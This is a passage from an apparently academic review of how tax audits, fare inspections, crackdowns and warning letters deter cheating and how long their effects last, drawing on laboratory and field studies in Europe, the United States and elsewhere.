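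As with the mills, the firms under suspicion supply the data. Unusually high accruals are only a sign of manipulation, and a manager who becomes nervous about them can raise profits in other ways, such as postponing research spending. Accruals could also fall without any deterrence if the industry is in decline when a fraud comes to light.

Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct*, found evidence that perceived risk matters too. Firms near an SEC office, or in areas where the SEC had been more active, were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. The SEC was also more likely to investigate firms near its offices, so these firms may simply have judged their risk correctly. But a correction is a kind of self-report, so a firm that never admits an error looks the same in these data as one that never made any.

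News of penalties may also lose its effect as it becomes familiar. *The Deterrent Effect of Anti-Bribery Law Enforcement on the Quality of Earnings* (2017) examined 241 American investigations of foreign bribery between 1978 and 2015. After an investigation became public, other firms' accounts became more reliable, but those of the investigated firms did not. The improvement was significant only for cases that became public before 2005. Firms that had already seen many such cases may have learned little from one more, just as three visits barely changed the experienced trader's estimate in the earlier example.

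## Laboratory crackdowns and how people misjudge the next check

None of the field studies so far compared a sweep with the same number of inspections spread out over time. This comparison is easy in a laboratory, because the experimenter decides when each check happens and sees every violation, including those that no inspector catches. Experimenters can also measure perceived risk directly, by paying participants to estimate how likely the next check is.

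### Bus passengers in Lyon

Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2017), in *The Efficiency of Crackdowns*, recruited 279 people in Lyon, France, to play a game about bus fares. Most had just got off a bus or tram at the main railway station, and 35 came from the office where passengers pay fines for travelling without a ticket. About 72% counted as real fare-dodgers because they came from the fines office, could not show a ticket for the trip they had just made, or admitted to travelling without one at least once in ten trips.

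The game lasted 60 "days". Each day participants chose on a tablet whether to buy a ticket for €1.70, then learned whether there had been a check. Anyone caught without a ticket paid the fare plus a €10 fine, so the deterrence threshold was 1.70/11.70, or 14.5%. Every version of the game had 12 checks, a rate of 20%. A passenger who knew the rate but not the dates would therefore have saved money by always buying a ticket, but participants knew only that checks could happen.

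The eight versions had 31 to 38 people each and differed in when the checks came and whether the tablet announced them. Dai and colleagues published the average share of days without a ticket and the average revenue from fares and fines. The table's figures for checked and unchecked days are estimates based on these averages and on the assumption that revenue from fines excludes the unpaid fares.

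| Timing of the 12 checks | No ticket, all days | Checked days | Unchecked days | Revenue per passenger per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over both months | 28% | 28% | 28% | €1.79 |
| Six in a row in each month | 36% | 26% | 39% | €1.59 |
| Six in a row, then six scattered | 25% | 24% | 25% | €1.74 |
| Six scattered, then six in a row | 29% | 28% | 29% | €1.76 |
| Twelve in a row in the first month | 38% | 20% | 43% | €1.44 |
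| Twelve in a row in the second month | 32% | 11% | 37% | €1.37 |
| Scattered, announced | 39% | 7% | 47% | €1.18 |
| Six in a row in each month, announced | 49% | 12% | 58% | €1.10 |

Two crackdowns led to more cheating than the same number of scattered checks, 36% against 28%. After adjusting for differences between participants and for how many checks each had just had in a row, Dai and colleagues put the gap at 10 percentage points, significant only at the 10% level. Adjusting for consecutive checks leaves out some of the benefit of a crackdown, because a run of checks deters people while it lasts, so the unadjusted gap of 8 points may be closer to the full effect. A crackdown in one month and scattered checks in the other did about as well as scattered checks throughout.

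Participants hardly reacted to the first six-day crackdown but did react to the second. Across all versions of the experiment, each additional consecutive check reduced the chance of cheating by about 6 percentage points on average. According to the statistical model, cheating halved after four days of checks and almost disappeared after eleven.

When the checks stopped, cheating rose above its level before the crackdown, making this one of the clearer examples of rebound. Part of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because cheating drifted upwards by about 0.3 points a day during the first month, even after allowing for the effect of the checks. The comparison with scattered checks avoids this problem. In the version with twelve early checks, 43% of passengers travelled without a ticket on unchecked days, nearly all of which came after the crackdown.

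This burst of cheating does not fit the simple learning model from earlier. Under that model, a passenger who starts with the shopkeeper's belief, Beta(1, 9), and sees 12 checks in the first 14 days would estimate the chance of a check at 13/24, or 54%. Her estimate would take 66 quiet days to fall below 14.5%, and only 46 days remained, so she would buy a ticket every day until the end. Real participants must have realised that the rate had changed, or given much more weight to the latest days. Dai and colleagues also suggest moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel entitled to behave badly, but their design cannot separate these explanations.

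Each day the tablet told participants whether there would be a check, so they also knew when they could cheat safely. With scattered checks, this cut cheating on checked days from about 28% to 7% but raised it on the far more numerous unchecked days from 28% to 47%. An authority that announces only the start of a sweep reveals much less about when it will check. Many participants were honest even without the threat of a check, since about half bought a ticket on days when they knew nobody would check.

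### Constant checks, irregular checks and bribery

If participants in Lyon noticed when the crackdown ended, the regularity of the checks may have helped them. Dai, Hogarth and Villeval (2014) tested this in *Ambiguity on Audits and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, using groups of three players. In each of 50 rounds, each player had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account, which paid every player half of the total. A token in the account was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but half a token to the person who gave it. If there was an audit, a player who had given less than the average of the other two paid a fine proportional to the shortfall.

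Some groups had an audit in each of the first 22 rounds. Others had seven audits at irregular intervals, with fines three times as large. All audits stopped permanently after round 22, without notice. Both sets of groups contributed about the same amount while the audits lasted. Afterwards, contributions collapsed almost immediately in the groups that had been audited every round, while the others kept cooperating for much longer.

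A round without an audit is much stronger evidence that the audits have ended if every earlier round had one. Suppose a player is 90% sure that the audits are continuing. If she expects an audit in 95% of rounds, a single round without one cuts her confidence to 31%. If she expects an audit in a third of rounds, a single round without one cuts her confidence to 86%, and it takes six in a row before she thinks the audits have probably ended.

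The larger fine could also explain some of the difference. Keeping back a token gained a player half a token but cost 1.25 tokens at a constant audit or 3.75 at an irregular one. The risk of an audit therefore had to exceed 40% for the small fine to deter players, but only 13% for the large one. A player who put the risk at 25% would stop contributing under the small fine and continue under the large one. A further version combined irregular audits with the small fine, but it does not settle the matter. It had seven audits in 22 rounds, a rate of 32%, which is below the 40% threshold, so even a player who judged the risk correctly would have gained by not contributing. The players' paid estimates of the risk are better evidence, and they dropped sharply after constant audits and slowly after irregular ones.

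In Banuri and Eckel's *Cracking Down on Bribery* (2014), players knew when the crackdown was on. A firm could bribe an official for a favour that was worth 30 tokens to the firm and cost a citizen 35. The citizen could punish them only in the middle ten of 30 rounds, when he could spend up to 15 tokens, each taking two away from the firm or the official.

Banuri and Eckel ran the game in the United States and Pakistan, expecting that a crackdown might have a more lasting effect where bribery is less common. The crackdown had some effect while it lasted, mainly in the United States. But in both countries bribery in the last ten rounds did not differ significantly from the first ten. Participants knew whether punishment was still possible, so the experiment tested whether a crackdown leaves people more honest once the risk has gone, and found no sign that it does. The comparison could still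 have missed a lasting effect if bribery tends to grow as the same partners learn to trust each other, because without the crackdown it would then have ended above its starting level.

### The bomb-crater effect

In these games, people became more honest during a run of checks. But in experiments with isolated tax audits, participants have often declared less income immediately after an audit. In 2005, Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone named this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who were said to hide in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

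Psychologists have offered two main explanations. One is misjudged chance, also known as the gambler's fallacy. If a die roll gives each round a one-third chance of an audit, the chance of audits in both of the next two rounds is one-ninth. But once the first audit has happened, the chance of one in the next round is still one-third, and people who forget this feel too safe. The other is loss repair, in which people cheat to win back money they lost to a fine. Only loss repair requires a fine, so the behaviour of honest taxpayers after an audit should help to distinguish the two.

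Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, tested this with 50 students in Vienna. After everyone had declared their income, one student rolled a die, and a 1 or a 2 meant that everyone in the session was audited. Participants declared 63% of their income in rounds with an audit and 56% in the round after. Honest and dishonest participants reduced their declarations by similar amounts, which favours misjudged chance as the explanation. In interviews, many said they knew the odds had not changed but still felt another audit was less likely.

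The seven-point drop probably overstates the effect. The die was rolled after people made their declarations, so it could not have made them more honest in the rounds with an audit. The 63% in those rounds was above the experiment's average of 59% by luck. Everyone in a session also faced the same sequence of audits, so the experiment had only five separate sequences.

In an earlier experiment with 72 students, Maciejovsky and colleagues found some indirect evidence of loss repair. Participants traded assets as well as paying tax, and after an audit, those who were fined sold 40% of their assets, compared with 16% for the others. They seem to have rebuilt their cash that way rather than by evading more tax. When the probability of an audit was 30%, honesty fell after an audit and then recovered, as it would if people misjudged the chance of another audit. When the probability was 15%, honesty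 kept falling for the four rounds the researchers tracked. This looks more like fear wearing off, although a recovery could have come later.

In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) ran a longer game in which 120 students in Trento each filed 60 tax returns. In the group with randomly timed audits, 53% of audited returns that were fully honest were followed by a lower payment, compared with 37% of those that were dishonest. If loss repair explained the drop, it should have been more common after dishonest returns. But the comparison is uneven, because participants who had paid everything could only pay the same or less, while those who had paid nothing could not pay less.

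Kastlunger and colleagues thought that loss repair played a minor role, because larger fines went with lower payments in the next round (a correlation of −0.47). But they calculated this only for cheats who then paid even less. In that group, someone who had paid 20 of the 200 due would receive a large fine and could then pay only less than 20, while someone who had paid 180 would receive a small fine and could then pay anything below 180. The correlation would therefore be negative even if nobody cared about recovering a loss.

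The same problem affects the Lyon experiment, where participants were 18.5 points more likely to cheat the day after a fine. Dai and colleagues suggest that some were trying to recover their loss. However, only passengers without a ticket could be fined, so those fined were also more likely to be habitual cheats.

Misjudging the chance of another check may not fully explain why people become less honest just after an audit. In *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016) found that participants who correctly updated their estimates of the risk also became less honest at that point.

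### Does the effect survive a comparison group?

Kasper and Alm (2022), in *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist*, argue that many earlier experiments lacked a proper comparison. Participants' declarations varied a lot from round to round even without audits. They found little difference between people who had just been audited and people who had not.

Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, did find a difference, which depended on what people could learn from an audit. They paid 273 participants in Vienna for accurate estimates of the audit risk, and subtracted the average change in each person's estimates between rounds from the change after an audit.

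| How the experiment selected returns for audit | Change in share of income declared after an audit (percentage points) | Change in perceived risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with a known probability of 10% | −13.2 | −4.3 |
| At random, with an unknown probability between 5% and 15% | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| The 10% of participants who declared least | +19.2 | −5.2 |

The first row is good evidence that people misjudge chance. Participants saw on screen in every round that the probability was 10%, and they could earn money by giving the right answer, yet they lowered their estimates after an audit. In the second row, an audit carried some information about the true rate, which seems to have cancelled much of the error. The change in declared income was too small to distinguish from zero.

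Part of the increase in the third row is probably regression to the mean, because the participants selected for an audit had just declared unusually little. Their lower estimate of the risk of another audit was reasonable, since the audits targeted whoever declared least and they were now declaring more.

Kasper and Rablen suspected that much of the negative effect came from censoring, meaning that people who already declare everything cannot become more honest. They excluded participants who had declared everything in a round with an audit or nothing in a round without one. The effect in the first row then changed from −13.2 to +7.3.

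This correction seems to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose participants ignore audits and toss a coin each round to declare everything or nothing. On average they declare as much after an audit as before. But if the analysis drops those who declared everything when audited, only people who declared nothing remain. Half of them will declare everything next time, so the audit appears to raise honesty by 50 points. Although a ceiling can hide an increase after random audits, it can't turn no effect into a fall of 13 points. The uncorrected figure is therefore more believable.

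### Memory and recent experience

A recent check can also frighten people because it is easy to remember. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A bar owner who has just watched the Milan raid on television can picture an inspector at the till, and may therefore overestimate the risk of a raid. As the memory fades, the perceived risk falls, even without evidence that raids have become less common.

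Recency is a related tendency to give the latest events too much weight. In a simple model, the shopkeeper moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each day's outcome. If the fraction is one-fifth, a visit raises her estimate from 10% to 28% (10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%), and each day without a visit then cuts it by a fifth. The table compares this with the earlier Beta model, in which she weighs every day equally. In both models, she starts at 10% and cheats when her estimate is below 20%.

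| Visits in a row | Estimate with equal weights | Quiet days until she cheats | Estimate with recency | Quiet days until she cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | Never stops | 28% | 2 |
| 3 | 31% | 8 | 54% | 5 |
| 12 | 59% | 44 | 94% | 7 |

If a shopkeeper judges the risk of inspection mostly from recent experience, even one visit deters her briefly, but making the sweep four times as long keeps her honest for only two more days after it ends. This fits the quick return of cheating after the long crackdowns in Lyon. It also supports Sherman's advice to keep crackdowns short, although a shopkeeper who knows the sweep is over would behave in much the same way.

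With recency, the perceived risk of a check is highest just after one has happened and falls with every day without one, whereas with the bomb-crater effect it is lowest at first and rises as people begin to feel that another check is due.

Experiments suggest that the bomb-crater effect occurs only when checks are isolated and people think they know the rate. In Trento, Kastlunger and colleagues told participants that the probability of an audit was 15%. Randomly timed audits made participants less honest in the next round. In two groups whose audits began with three in a row, participants had seen that one audit could follow another, and they tended to be more honest after an audit. A sweep usually consists of many checks close together at an unknown rate, so fear should dominate at first and then fade. The bomb-crater effect is a greater risk with single audits, but field studies often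 find that people are more honest after them.

Sometimes people who cheat after a check have judged the risk correctly. A fourth group in Trento had an audit every second round until round 18, so the round after an audit was safe, as was the period after the predictable inspections in Chile. Participants evidently noticed. They paid 17% less in tax and fines than the other groups, and much of the saving came from avoiding fines.

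Kastlunger and colleagues also measured how long the effect of early audits lasted. The group with nine audits in the first 20 rounds paid an average of 144 of the 200 due in rounds 11 to 20, and 141 in the ten rounds after the audits ended. Payments then fell to 104, 82 and 71 in the next three blocks of ten rounds. In a second experiment with 60 students, one of the nine audits came after round 31, and payments did not drop significantly until the last ten rounds. A single later audit may therefore be a cheap way to extend a sweep's effect. However, this compares two separate experiments, and the students in the second were mostly men.

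Concentrating the audits seemed to reduce honesty overall in Lyon, but it did not in Trento. There, average tax payments per round, before fines, were 113 with random audits and 111 and 120 in the two groups with concentrated audits. Perhaps this is because the Trento students knew the average probability of an audit, so a long spell without audits gave them less reason to think that audits had become rare.

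### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

Recency also affects the choice between more inspections and larger fines. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 units for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. This resembles the choice between buying a ticket and risking a fine. The certain loss appealed to 64% of students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who learned them by sampling outcomes. Many of the students who sampled had seen few or no large losses, and they gave more weight to their later samples.

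When fines are heavy but rare, most fare-dodgers can go weeks without being caught, which may lead them to believe that cheating is safe. For example, a €10 fine on 20% of days and a €100 fine on 2% of days both cost a persistent fare-dodger €2 a day on average. But over 20 days, he has a 67% chance of avoiding every check under the heavy fine, compared with about 1% under the light one.

Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues tested this in 2021, in four studies with 816 participants who repeatedly had the chance to break a rule for money. With the average cost of fines held equal, frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones, even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage disappeared when the less frequent inspections were still moderately common. The irregular audits in the shared-account game came in about a third of rounds, which may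 have been often enough for players to keep expecting them. This may be why they worked as well as constant audits while they lasted.

### Small stakes and short horizons

Mistakes in these games cost participants little money. In Lyon only three of the 60 days counted towards a participant's payment, so skipping a €1.70 ticket saved 8.5 cents on average, and only for participants who were paid for the bus game rather than another task. The estimates in the table of fare-dodging suggest that between 7% and 12% of passengers travelled without a ticket on days when the tablet had displayed a message to expect a check. They had nothing to gain, so they were probably inattentive or curious.

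Choices in the game were still related to how people behave outside the laboratory. After allowing for age, income and other differences, fare-dodgers from the station were 24 percentage points more likely to cheat in the game than other passengers, and the timing of the checks affected them more. But in the Trento and Vienna tax games, many participants were students with little experience of paying tax, and the penalties did not include public exposure or a criminal record.

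Laboratory time is harder to convert into real time. Participants in Lyon took an average of 37 minutes to complete the bus game and four other parts of the study, so each "day" in the game lasted seconds. The Trento students' ten rounds of honesty after their audits could correspond to ten years of annual tax returns if people learn from each return they file, or to a few minutes if the effect fades because people forget the audit.

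## How long an individual tax audit or warning letter changes reporting

A tax audit often changes what a person reports for several years, whereas Milan's traders seem to have paid more VAT for only a month or two after the televised raid. The best measurements come from Britain, Norway and Denmark, where tax authorities choose some returns at random for audit. These measurements suggest that much of the lasting change is not due to fear of the next audit.

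Ordinary audits are a poor guide to how long an audit changes reporting, because tax officers choose returns that look suspicious, such as those with an unusually low profit. Reported profit would probably rise the next year even if the audit had no effect, through regression to the mean. When the authority picks taxpayers at random, those it picks and the eligible taxpayers it doesn't pick are alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the audits.

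### Random audits in Britain

Each year HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, selects a random sample of people who have to file a self-assessment return for audit. About 9 million people had to file in the years studied, including the self-employed, landlords, company directors and many pensioners. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used this programme, which covered more than 53,000 returns, and found that audits raised reported tax for five years. The extra tax people reported after an audit made up 60 to 65% of the revenue it raised.

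Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) give more detail in a working paper with the same title. HMRC does not tell people whether their audit is random, so they should react as they would to an ordinary one. Officers skipped about a third of the selected audits, mostly for lack of time, and the skipped cases may have differed from the rest. The researchers therefore compared everyone HMRC had selected with people it could have selected but did not. They then divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in the two groups' audit rates, about 0.66, much as Johnson did for press releases.

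The auditors found that 36% of the people audited had underpaid, by an average of £2,314, which comes to £826 per audit. Reported tax then rose, peaked two years after the audited year and was nearly back to normal by the eighth. The peak came late because audits ended an average of 14 months after the person filed the return, and most people had filed another by then. The extra tax added up to £1,230 per audit over five years and £1,530 over eight. If the £826 is included in the total, the extra tax made up 60% of it over five years and 65% over eight, which matches the published range.

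In an early draft, *How long-lasting are the effects of audits?*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2015) reported a much larger effect, with people selected for audit paying between £500 and £1,600 more a year for at least ten years. At the top of that range, one year's gain exceeds the eight-year total in the later version. The draft covered only people who stayed in self-assessment, and they warned that this could mislead. If audited people with low profits had stopped filing, the average for the rest would have risen without anyone becoming more honest. The later version allowed for how long each person had been filing and removed the largest 1% of amounts. Either change could have reduced the estimate.

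### Audits in other countries

The Norwegian tax administration randomly checked one line of the tax return, "other deductions", which people fill in themselves for costs such as a home office. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied these checks for 2009 to 2011 in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*. Officers found errors in 36% of the claims, but fewer than 1% of the people audited received a penalty. People who had made errors claimed 12% less in the following year and 5% less in the fifth, while those whose claims were correct did not change their behaviour. The paper's final version extends the improvement to six years, though six years of data exist only for people audited for 2009.

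Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, separated honest mistakes from deliberate evasion in more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes, using tax officers' records of how serious each error was and whether the taxpayer seemed willing to follow the rules. Over five years, people who had made honest mistakes paid extra tax equal to 340% of the audit's correction. Someone who had made the same mistake every year and then stopped for good would have paid 500%, so about two-thirds of the correction lasted. Deliberate evaders showed almost no lasting change.

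Other studies use audits of returns that officers selected because they looked risky. In Italy, self-employed people and sole proprietors reported about 8% more income after an audit than similar people who were not audited. The effect was larger in the second and third years than in the first, but for most of these taxpayers the data cover only one year. When the agency withdrew its claim because it had made a mistake, the taxpayer's later reports did not change.

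Small Chilean companies are the main exception. In *Small Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits*, Agostini, Atal and Repetto found that declared profits rose by about 13% in the year of the audit and were still about 5% higher a year later. They write in the introduction that they detected no effect after that, but their estimates for all the firms together show statistically significant falls of about 5% in the second year and 9% in the third, which would amount to a rebound. But the data run only from 2009 to 2012, so the third-year figure depends on firms audited in 2009, which have no earlier year for comparison. The tax authority also summoned the audited firms because their returns disagreed with other records, so they may have differed from the comparison firms in ways that matching on age, size, region and sector did not remove.

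In the United States, the effect of an audit on reporting seems to depend on whether it is done in person or by post. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared about 17,000 audited self-employed people with 360,000 others, weighted to resemble them on more than 200 characteristics. In-person audits raised reported tax substantially. Postal audits raised it if they began after the taxpayer had filed the following year's return, but slightly reduced it if they began before then. An in-person audit costs the tax authority about $6,400 and a postal audit under $600. By 2023, about 85% of audits were postal.

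| Taxpayers | How officers chose them | Longest follow-up | Later change in what they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, self-assessment | At random | 8 years | More tax for 5 years, near normal by the eighth |
| Norway, deductions | At random | 6 years | After errors, claims 12% lower in year 1 and 5% lower in year 5 |
| Denmark, self-employed | At random | 5 years | Lasting rise after honest mistakes, almost none after evasion |
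| Italy, self-employed | By risk | 4–5 years | Income about 8% higher on average |
| Chile, small companies | By risk | 3 years | Profits 5% higher in year 1, then 5% and 9% lower |
| US, audited in person | By risk | 2 years | Tax 21–42% higher |
| US, audited by post | By risk | 2 years | Tax between 6% lower and 26% higher |

### What the authority learns from an audit

Advani and colleagues argue that the British effect lasts because an audit gives HMRC an accurate record of the person's income. Suppose an audit finds that a landlord has been declaring only £6,000 of his £10,000 in rent. If he declares £6,000 again next year for the same house, the drop will look odd. A plumber's earnings can easily fall by 40% in a bad year, so a false return from him attracts less attention. The record also becomes less useful with time, because the landlord may have sold the house or let it for less.

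A tax authority's information about a person's income goes out of date as that income changes. Suppose the income varies around its average with a standard deviation of £10,000, and the correlation between one year's income and a later year's is *r* after one year and *r*^*h* after *h* years. An authority that knows the true income in one year can forecast the income *h* years later with a typical error of £10,000 × √(1 − *r*^(2*h*)).

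| Years since the audit | Typical error, stable income (*r* = 0.98) | Typical error, volatile income (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | £7,100 |
| 3 | £3,400 | £9,400 |
| 5 | £4,300 | £9,900 |
| 8 | £5,300 | £10,000 |

If someone with a stable income hides £5,000 in the first year, their reported income differs from the forecast by two and a half times the typical forecast error. By the eighth year, a £5,000 difference is within the typical error. For someone with a volatile income, it is within the typical error from the first year.

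The British tax returns broadly fit this pattern. The effect on reported pension income was still at about 80% of its peak after six years, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost vanished within three years of their peaks. Across the types of income studied, the effect faded more slowly when the income was more stable.

A sweep gives the tax authority much less information than an audit does. The inspectors at Milan's tills learned what each venue took on one busy Saturday, which is a poor guide to its income over a year. They learned nothing about the bakeries and pharmacies that seem to have paid more tax after news of the sweep. Once those traders thought inspectors were unlikely to come, the authority had no records that would help it spot a false return.

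However, it is unclear how HMRC would use its records to catch anyone. The model assumes that the result of one audit does not affect the chance of another, and Advani and colleagues say this accurately describes British practice. An old record could help an officer who had already opened a new audit for another reason. Otherwise, it can deter only people who believe HMRC will compare their returns with it.

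### Fear, mistakes and the bomb-crater effect

Fear could plausibly explain an effect that lasts five years, because someone who files once a year has few chances to learn that another audit is unlikely. Suppose a taxpayer has a deterrence threshold of 15% and starts with the same belief as the shopkeeper in the earlier example, Beta(1, 9). One audit raises his estimate of the yearly risk to 2/11, or 18%, and each year without an audit then lowers it a little. He files three honest returns and cheats on the fourth, when his estimate is 2/14, or 14%.

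Fear of another audit should fade at the same pace for every kind of income a person has. Advani and colleagues tested this by comparing five kinds of income in all ten possible pairs, each time using people who had both kinds. In eight of the ten pairs, the effect faded faster for the less stable income. They put the probability of getting at least eight by chance at 5.5%, which is correct if the pairs are independent. But the pairs are drawn from the same five kinds of income, so their results are probably related. If the five kinds were instead ranked at random by how fast the effect faded, at least eight pairs would fit this pattern about 12% of the time.

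British taxpayers whose returns were correct did not report more tax afterwards, and neither did Norwegians whose claims were correct. This is only limited evidence against fear as the explanation, because most of them were probably honest already and had nothing more to declare. Stronger evidence is that penalties made little difference in Britain beyond the timing of the rise, and that Norwegian reporting improved with hardly any penalties. According to Advani and colleagues, random audits in the United States brought in about 1.5 times their direct yield over the next five years, as in Britain. The American tax authority had told people they were chosen at random, so they had little reason to expect another audit soon.

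*Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects of tax enforcement?* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2021) reports a Norwegian trial that measured fear of future audits directly. It covered about 15,000 people whose deductions looked most likely to be wrong. The tax administration randomly assigned a third of them to an audit by post and a third to a letter asking them to check their claims again, and handled the rest as usual. In the next return, the audited group claimed 29% less in self-reported deductions than the group handled as usual, and the letter group claimed 11% less.

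About 1,100 of these people later rated the chance of an audit from 1 ("not likely at all") to 7 ("certainly"). The untreated group's average was 3.9. The audit raised it by only 0.2 and the letter had no detectable effect, so Kotsadam and colleagues concluded that better knowledge of the rules was the more likely reason for the change in claims. But a small average increase can come from a large change in a few people. The audit reduced the share of people claiming more than a trivial amount by 12 percentage points. If the whole increase in perceived risk came from a group of that size, each of them would have moved up by almost two points, which might be enough to deter them from claiming. The letter is better evidence for the knowledge explanation because it reduced claims without measurably increasing perceived risk.

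Correcting honest mistakes explains the British pattern about as well as the information account does. A pensioner who misunderstands how to report an annuity makes the same mistake every year, so correcting it raises his reported income for as long as the annuity lasts. A self-employed person who wrongly claims the cost of a van may not buy another for ten years, so the correction may not change what he reports until then. The effect of a correction would therefore last longer for stable income even if HMRC kept no records from the audit.

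The Danish results favour this explanation more clearly. Auditors also learned about the evaders' incomes, so if that knowledge discouraged underreporting, evaders should have improved most. Christiansen instead found lasting improvement among people who had been confused. Both groups were self-employed, so volatile income, which would make the auditors' information less useful, does not readily explain why the evaders relapsed. The main doubt is whether officers labelled taxpayers correctly, since a large one-off omission may look deliberate and also leave little to correct in later years.

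If this is right, a five-year effect is a poor measure of how long an audit deters cheating. Among deliberate evaders in Denmark, the effect seems to have faded at least as quickly as that of a sweep. Christiansen estimates that, counting later payments, auditing people likely to have made honest mistakes would raise 87% more revenue than auditing the worst offenders. But fewer evaders would then be audited, and he suggests that personal guidance might correct the mistakes more cheaply.

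In laboratory tax games, people often comply less just after an audit because they underestimate the chance of another. This "bomb-crater effect" is hard to find in these studies. Advani and colleagues saw no sign of it, even among people whose returns were correct and who might have felt safe for a while. Agostini and colleagues suggest it as one reason for the later falls in what Chilean firms declared, along with a wish to recover the cost of the audit. But the effect should be strongest just after an audit, when those firms were still declaring more than usual.

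The American postal audits are a better candidate, because those that began early reduced reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. But most people audited by post say in surveys that they have not had an audit, so they can hardly be assuming that a second one is unlikely. They may instead have learned that the checks are shallow. An earlier study, *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (2019), covered about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Beer and colleagues cite its published version as evidence that audits can reduce compliance when they fail to detect errors, but they consider the cause of the falls after early postal audits unresolved.

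### Letters that threaten an audit

A threatening letter can raise perceived risk without an inspection, so it should show the effect of fear more clearly than an audit does. In 1995, as part of an experiment with about 47,000 taxpayers, Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found that recipients with low and middle incomes increased their tax payments compared with people who got no letter. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) lists extra examination of returns among the experiment's methods, so the threat was apparently real.

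High-income recipients instead reported sharply lower incomes. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, an earlier paper on the experiment, Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation. Suppose a taxpayer owes 100 and expects to settle halfway between that and whatever he reports. Reporting 80 would lead to a bill of 90, and reporting 40 to a bill of 70. Normally he might report 80 to avoid attracting an audit, but once the state has promised one, he has less reason to report that much.

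In Denmark, researchers audited a random half of a sample and, the next year, sent threatening letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. According to Advani and colleagues' 2015 draft, both the audits and the letters affected the income that people reported themselves, but not income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported.

A letter can reduce evasion without raising the perceived risk of an audit. Kotsadam and colleagues mention an experiment in Uruguay in which letters about the probability of an audit made firms think one was less likely, yet the firms still evaded less. Perhaps the letters made audits more salient, and this outweighed the drop in estimated risk.

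In *Location Matters*, Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025) followed 12,000 small businesses in Indonesia for a year after the tax authority sent some of them one of three letters. The letter warning of enforcement raised the share of businesses declaring tax owed on a return by nearly 40 percentage points. It increased payments by about $2.75 a month per business, or roughly $30 over the year for each dollar spent. But in Jakarta, the letters reduced compliance among businesses within 500 metres of a tax office, most of which were already compliant. An earlier World Bank trial with 24,000 Indonesian businesses found that deterrence messages had no effect on the amount paid, so the size of the effect in the later trial may depend on the letter or the place.

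These trials provide little evidence of how quickly the effect of a threat wears off. The Minnesota comparison covers one tax return, and the Danish one covers one year. The Indonesian result is an average, which would be the same if payments rose by $5.50 a month for half a year and then returned to normal. The effects of some messages without a threat have lasted longer. Dong and colleagues cite a trial in Argentina by Schächtele and colleagues (2023), in which an appeal to give something back for public services still had an effect two years later.

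### When no audit follows

A taxpayer who receives a letter threatening an audit can usually find out whether the authority meant it. Suppose he puts his risk of an audit at 5%, then receives a letter promising one and is 80% sure that it is genuine. His perceived risk rises to 81%. If no audit comes, he knows that the letter was a bluff, so his estimate falls back to 5% and he will probably ignore the next letter.

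The effect of a less definite threat should last longer. If the letter gives a 50% chance of an audit every year, the taxpayer's perceived risk rises only to 41%, but a year without an audit lowers it only to about 36%. Contributions in the laboratory lasted longer after irregular audits than after constant ones for much the same reason.

Silence after a warning letter can also mean that an officer checked the return and found nothing. In the Norwegian trial, officers contacted the people they audited only if they found an error or wanted documents. An evader who hears nothing may conclude that an officer checked his return and missed what he had hidden. He would then fear future audits less, even if he still thought them likely.

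The Norwegian letter gives some evidence of what happens without an audit, though it asked people to check their claims and did not threaten them. Recipients reduced their claims by an average of about 3,600 kroner (roughly $430) in the year they received it. In their next return, before the administration had audited most of them, they claimed 3,900 kroner less than the untreated group. Even recipients who had at first ignored the letter claimed about 2,900 kroner less. The effect had not faded after a year, perhaps because recipients had learned a rule and there was no threat they could discover was empty.

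Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement*, estimate that an audit cost about five times as much as a letter and reduced deductions by about five times as much. They could not follow the audit and letter groups for longer because the tax administration's lawyers insisted on equal treatment, so it also audited the letter and untreated groups in 2019.

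## Continuous monitoring: third-party reports, withholding and electronic receipts

A warning letter stops deterring a taxpayer once he notices that no audit has followed. This can't happen if the tax authority holds a second record of his income and compares it with his return every year. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and in some countries card companies report shops' card sales. Someone who declares less than these records show will probably be contacted, however long ago the last inspection was.

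### Why matched records keep working

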